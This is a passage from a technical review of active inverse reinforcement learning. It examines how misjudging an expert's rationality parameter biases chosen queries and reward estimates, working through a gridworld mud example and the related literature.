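Raising the probability from 0.55 to 0.95 halves the length of edge the demonstration reveals, and raising it further to 0.99 shortens that length only slightly more. A learner could start with a strict requirement and relax it only where the edge remains uncertain.

For driving, the expert can give such demonstrations in a simulator, as Bajgar and colleagues suggest for trajectory queries in general. This removes the physical danger, but the demonstrations can reveal a constraint only if the simulator reproduces it. A simulator can show where the kerb is, but a driver who avoids ice because of how it feels under the wheels may not avoid it in the simulator.

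Exploration by the learner is riskier. BEAR explores uncertain states, including forbidden ones. PCSE limits the cost of its exploration, but the limit initially has no effect because the first margin is 40, and with γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, no policy can accumulate a cost above 10. Both strategies therefore belong in a simulator or in places where breaking the constraint does little harm.

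If GP-ACL requests a demonstration that starts inside the forbidden region, the expert has to refuse. The refusal shows that the starting point is forbidden, but the algorithm has no step that records this.

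## When the expert does not choose as the model assumes

Every way of scoring queries depends on a model of how the expert answers. A real expert may refuse to answer, which the model doesn't allow for, but more often will give an answer that the model allows, with a different probability than it predicts. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) assume that the learner knows β, as is usual in the field. But a person's β is hard to know in advance, and it may vary with the task and the controls.

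### Too much trust in each answer

In the mud example, the learner assumes that the expert at B crosses light mud with probability 0.9 and heavy mud with probability 0.2, which corresponds to β = 0.2. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, roughly what β = 0.07 would give.

| Crossings in a row | Learner's probability of light mud | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
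| 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.90 |

Under ActiveVaR's stopping rule with a 0.95 quantile, the learner stops after two crossings, when the chance of heavy mud is still 25%. With the correct probabilities it would need six crossings in a row. If the learner keeps asking at B until either hypothesis reaches 95%, it stops after about four questions on average and settles on the wrong hypothesis about 22% of the time. With the correct probabilities it would need about 16 questions and be wrong less than 5% of the time.

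The scores are also wrong. The learner calculates an expected gain of 0.397 bits from a question at B, but the true figure is 0.067 bits. The learner may therefore ask at B when another question would be more useful.

### Why choosing the questions can make this worse

With only two hypotheses, enough answers at B would lead the learner to the right one. This is no longer true if the penalty can take any value. Suppose light mud, with a true penalty of 8.8, lies at three places with detours of different lengths. The expert has β = 0.07, but the learner still assumes 0.2.

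| Path squares on the detour | Crossing is better if the penalty is below | Expert crosses | Penalty that fits if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9 | 54% | 10.2 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 68% | 16.0 |
| 4 | 27.8 | 79% | 21.2 |

The estimate depends on where the learner asks. Once its estimate is fairly precise, the learner expects to gain the most information by asking where it predicts the most even choice. At an estimate of 16.0, it predicts that the expert will cross 27%, 68% and 91% of the time, so it keeps asking at the three-square detour. The expert crosses there 68% of the time, as predicted, so further answers only make the learner more certain of 16.0. The apprentice then takes the two-square detour, although crossing would be better.

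*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect for questions chosen by expected information gain. Its main example is a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic curve. The most informative measurements for a straight line are at the two ends of the range, whatever earlier measurements showed. If the true curve is y = x² between −1 and 1, measuring only at the ends gives a flat line at height 1, whereas the flat line that best fits the whole range is at height ⅓.

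Sloman and colleagues found that the bias grew as the model became less accurate and shrank when the model assumed more noise, which in inverse reinforcement learning means a lower β. They found the same pattern in a simulated experiment on learning preferences.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that a common Bayesian defence of active learning assumes a correct model. The defence is that the reason for asking a question does not matter, because Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the answer given the question.

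### Errors that remain with unlimited data

Even a learner that sees the expert's exact action probabilities in every state can infer the wrong reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in the learner's model of the expert are harmless in this case. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the real expert takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. If the only error is in the rationality parameter β, the inferred reward also ranks all other policies correctly. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert has neither guarantee if its model is wrong in any way.

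These results allow every state and action to have its own reward. With that freedom, the learner in the mud example could fit penalties of 10.2, 16.0 and 21.2 at the three places, each of which makes crossing the better route there, consistent with the theorem. But a learner that assumes a single penalty for all mud cannot fit separate values. It also cannot make up for a wrong β by rescaling the whole reward, because the rewards for the path and the goal are already known. The results therefore do not protect this learner in the mud example, even though the error is only in β.

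Errors in the discount rate or the dynamics can do more damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that even an arbitrarily small error in either the discount rate or the dynamics can produce a distance of at least 0.5, at which two rewards have almost nothing in common.

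Potential-based shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert's discount rate is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91. Let Φ be 1,000 on one arbitrary square and 0 elsewhere. Adding 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward does not change the behaviour the learner predicts, so the learner may return the altered reward. At the true discount rate, the added terms no longer cancel. They leave a bonus of 10 for every step that ends on the square, which could draw the apprentice away from the goal.

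This is a worst case, and a prior that excludes such extreme rewards can prevent it. If only the mud's penalty is unknown, the same error in the discount rate lowers the estimate at B by just 1.4. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is among those allowed.

They also prove that two rewards can produce arbitrarily similar behaviour even when the distance between them is almost at its maximum of 1. At B, the expert crosses about 50.5% of the time with a penalty of 19.7 and about 49.5% of the time with a penalty of 19.9, yet the two penalties rank the routes in opposite order. An apprentice at B that mistakes one penalty for the other loses only about 0.1, so a large distance between rewards does not always mean a large loss.

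Better queries in the same environment cannot remove the errors, because these results already assume unlimited data from every state. The results also do not show whether active or random queries do more harm when there are only a few answers.

### Estimating β

The learner can estimate β instead of assuming it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this in a separate calibration phase. They give the person a known reward to pursue and find the β that best fits the person's responses. They test demonstrations, comparisons and feedback in which the person decides when to stop the robot.

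In simulated gridworlds, learning with the fitted β worked about as well as with the true value. It worked much better than assuming β = 1 when the simulated person made many mistakes. Fitting β also helped when the mistakes followed a systematic bias rather than the Boltzmann formula, and it helped in a study with real people.

Calibration takes the expert's time. Ghosal and colleagues collected five answers for each of four known rewards, then only five more to learn the unknown reward. Asking for 20 calibration answers is worthwhile mainly if the learner can use the same β for many tasks. If the expert gave 20 answers at B with a known penalty of 8.8, the standard error of β would be about 0.04, which is imprecise but small enough to distinguish 0.07 from 0.2. A person may also pursue an assigned reward more or less carefully than their own goals.

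When β is hard to estimate, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing too low rather than too high. A high value makes the learner overconfident. The probability of a mistaken answer from the expert under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

They also claim that if the expert never errs, no reward is more likely than the true one, whatever β is assumed. However, their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the mud example contradicts the claim. If the expert always crosses at B, a penalty of 0 is more likely than the true 8.8 for every positive β.

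Guessing β too low also causes problems. If the true β is 0.2 and the learner assumes 0.07, it needs to see six crossings instead of two to be 95% confident that the mud is light. If the penalty can take any value, then after many answers at B the learner would estimate it at −11.6, as if the expert liked mud. The apprentice would still choose the right route at B, so a low guess is safer for choosing routes than for learning the reward.

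The assumed β also affects which kind of question the learner asks. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, and less informative when it was high. A learner that overestimates β may therefore ask for demonstrations when comparisons would be more useful.

Learning β and the reward together avoids a separate calibration phase, but it requires varied questions. At the three-square detour, β = 0.2 with a penalty of 16.0 and β = 0.07 with a penalty of 8.8 both predict crossings 68% of the time. Only the second pair also predicts the 54% at the two-square detour. Comparing the two detours works because the expert's β is the same at both. For a more flexible model of the expert, Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn the reward and the model of behaviour together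 from a single set of data.

### Mixing in random questions

Random questions can reveal errors that the chosen questions do not. For example, with an estimate of 16.0, the learner expects about 5 crossings in 20 trips at the two-square detour, but the expert makes about 11, which clearly indicates an error.

After noticing the error, the learner still has to correct it by using the unexpected answers to change its model, for instance by estimating β. If it asks equally often at all three places but still assumes β = 0.2, its estimate settles at about 14.4, which is still far from 8.8, and the apprentice still takes the two-square detour.

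Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a question at random with a small probability and the highest-scoring one otherwise. They weight the answers so that, on average, the learner's total error equals what it would be if every question in the pool had been answered. With 100 possible questions, a budget of 10 and a 20% chance of a random pick, the first answer has a weight of 0.10 if it comes from the highest-scoring question and 4.6 if it comes from any other. A few answers to randomly picked questions can therefore dominate the result and make it noisy.

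The weighting helped in linear regression, where the model was too simple for the data. In neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, it removed the bias caused by actively choosing examples but made the trained models slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that these networks fit their training data too closely, which makes the error look too small, while actively chosen examples are unusually hard, which makes it look too large. These two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make the model worse.

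These experiments all used supervised learning, where each example has a correct label. The warning about simple models applies to rewards with few parameters, such as a single penalty for all mud. The experiments give no clear reason to expect weighting to help when a large neural network represents the reward. An active learner would also have to decide which states to weight most heavily, which in apprenticeship learning would be the states the apprentice will visit.

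### A guarantee for small errors

The guarantee for choosing environments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a known η, which plays the role of β. In an appendix, Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to experts who differ slightly from the model. These experts may have a somewhat mistaken idea of the task or a different η, as long as a single reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every available environment.

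If the expert departs from the model, the bound on the apprentice's regret gains a term proportional to the value the expert loses compared with the behaviour the model predicts. More demonstrations do not reduce this term. If only η is wrong, the expert's loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in η, so the upper limit on the loss is four times as high for a 10% error as for a 5% error.

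The closeness condition is very strict. The distance between the two rewards must be at most 1/R, where R is proportional to η and to roughly the square of the trajectory length. In the experiments, η is 20 and trajectories have 100 steps, so R is 202,000. For a reward vector of length 1 that the environments can fully identify, the assumed η must be correct to within about five parts in a million. The result shows how small errors affect the bound, but it gives no guarantee for an η estimated from a few dozen human answers.

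It also excludes people who depart from the model in only some environments, such as mazes with no route to a goal, because there may be no single reward that fits all their behaviour.

### Evidence from people

The tests of PAC-EIG, GP-ACL and the curvature-based choice of environments all used simulated experts, so they cannot show how well these methods work when a human expert makes mistakes.

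Brown and colleagues gave the driving demonstrations themselves, but they had designed the method and could not measure regret. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests with one kind of feedback at a time, people answered randomly chosen questions, so the results support fitting β but don't show whether choosing questions helps. The studies by Bıyık and colleagues tested chosen questions on people, but those questions, including the ones chosen to be easy, asked for comparisons.

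People may be less reliable in the situations that active methods choose. Drivers have less practice starting mid-skid, or on the wrong side of a barrier, than making ordinary trips. A β estimated from ordinary trips would then be too high for the chosen situations, and the learner would give the answers too much weight. A study could test this by giving each person both chosen and random starting states and estimating β separately for the two. The reward would have to be known, as in calibration, because otherwise a careless driver could look the same as one who cares little about the outcome.
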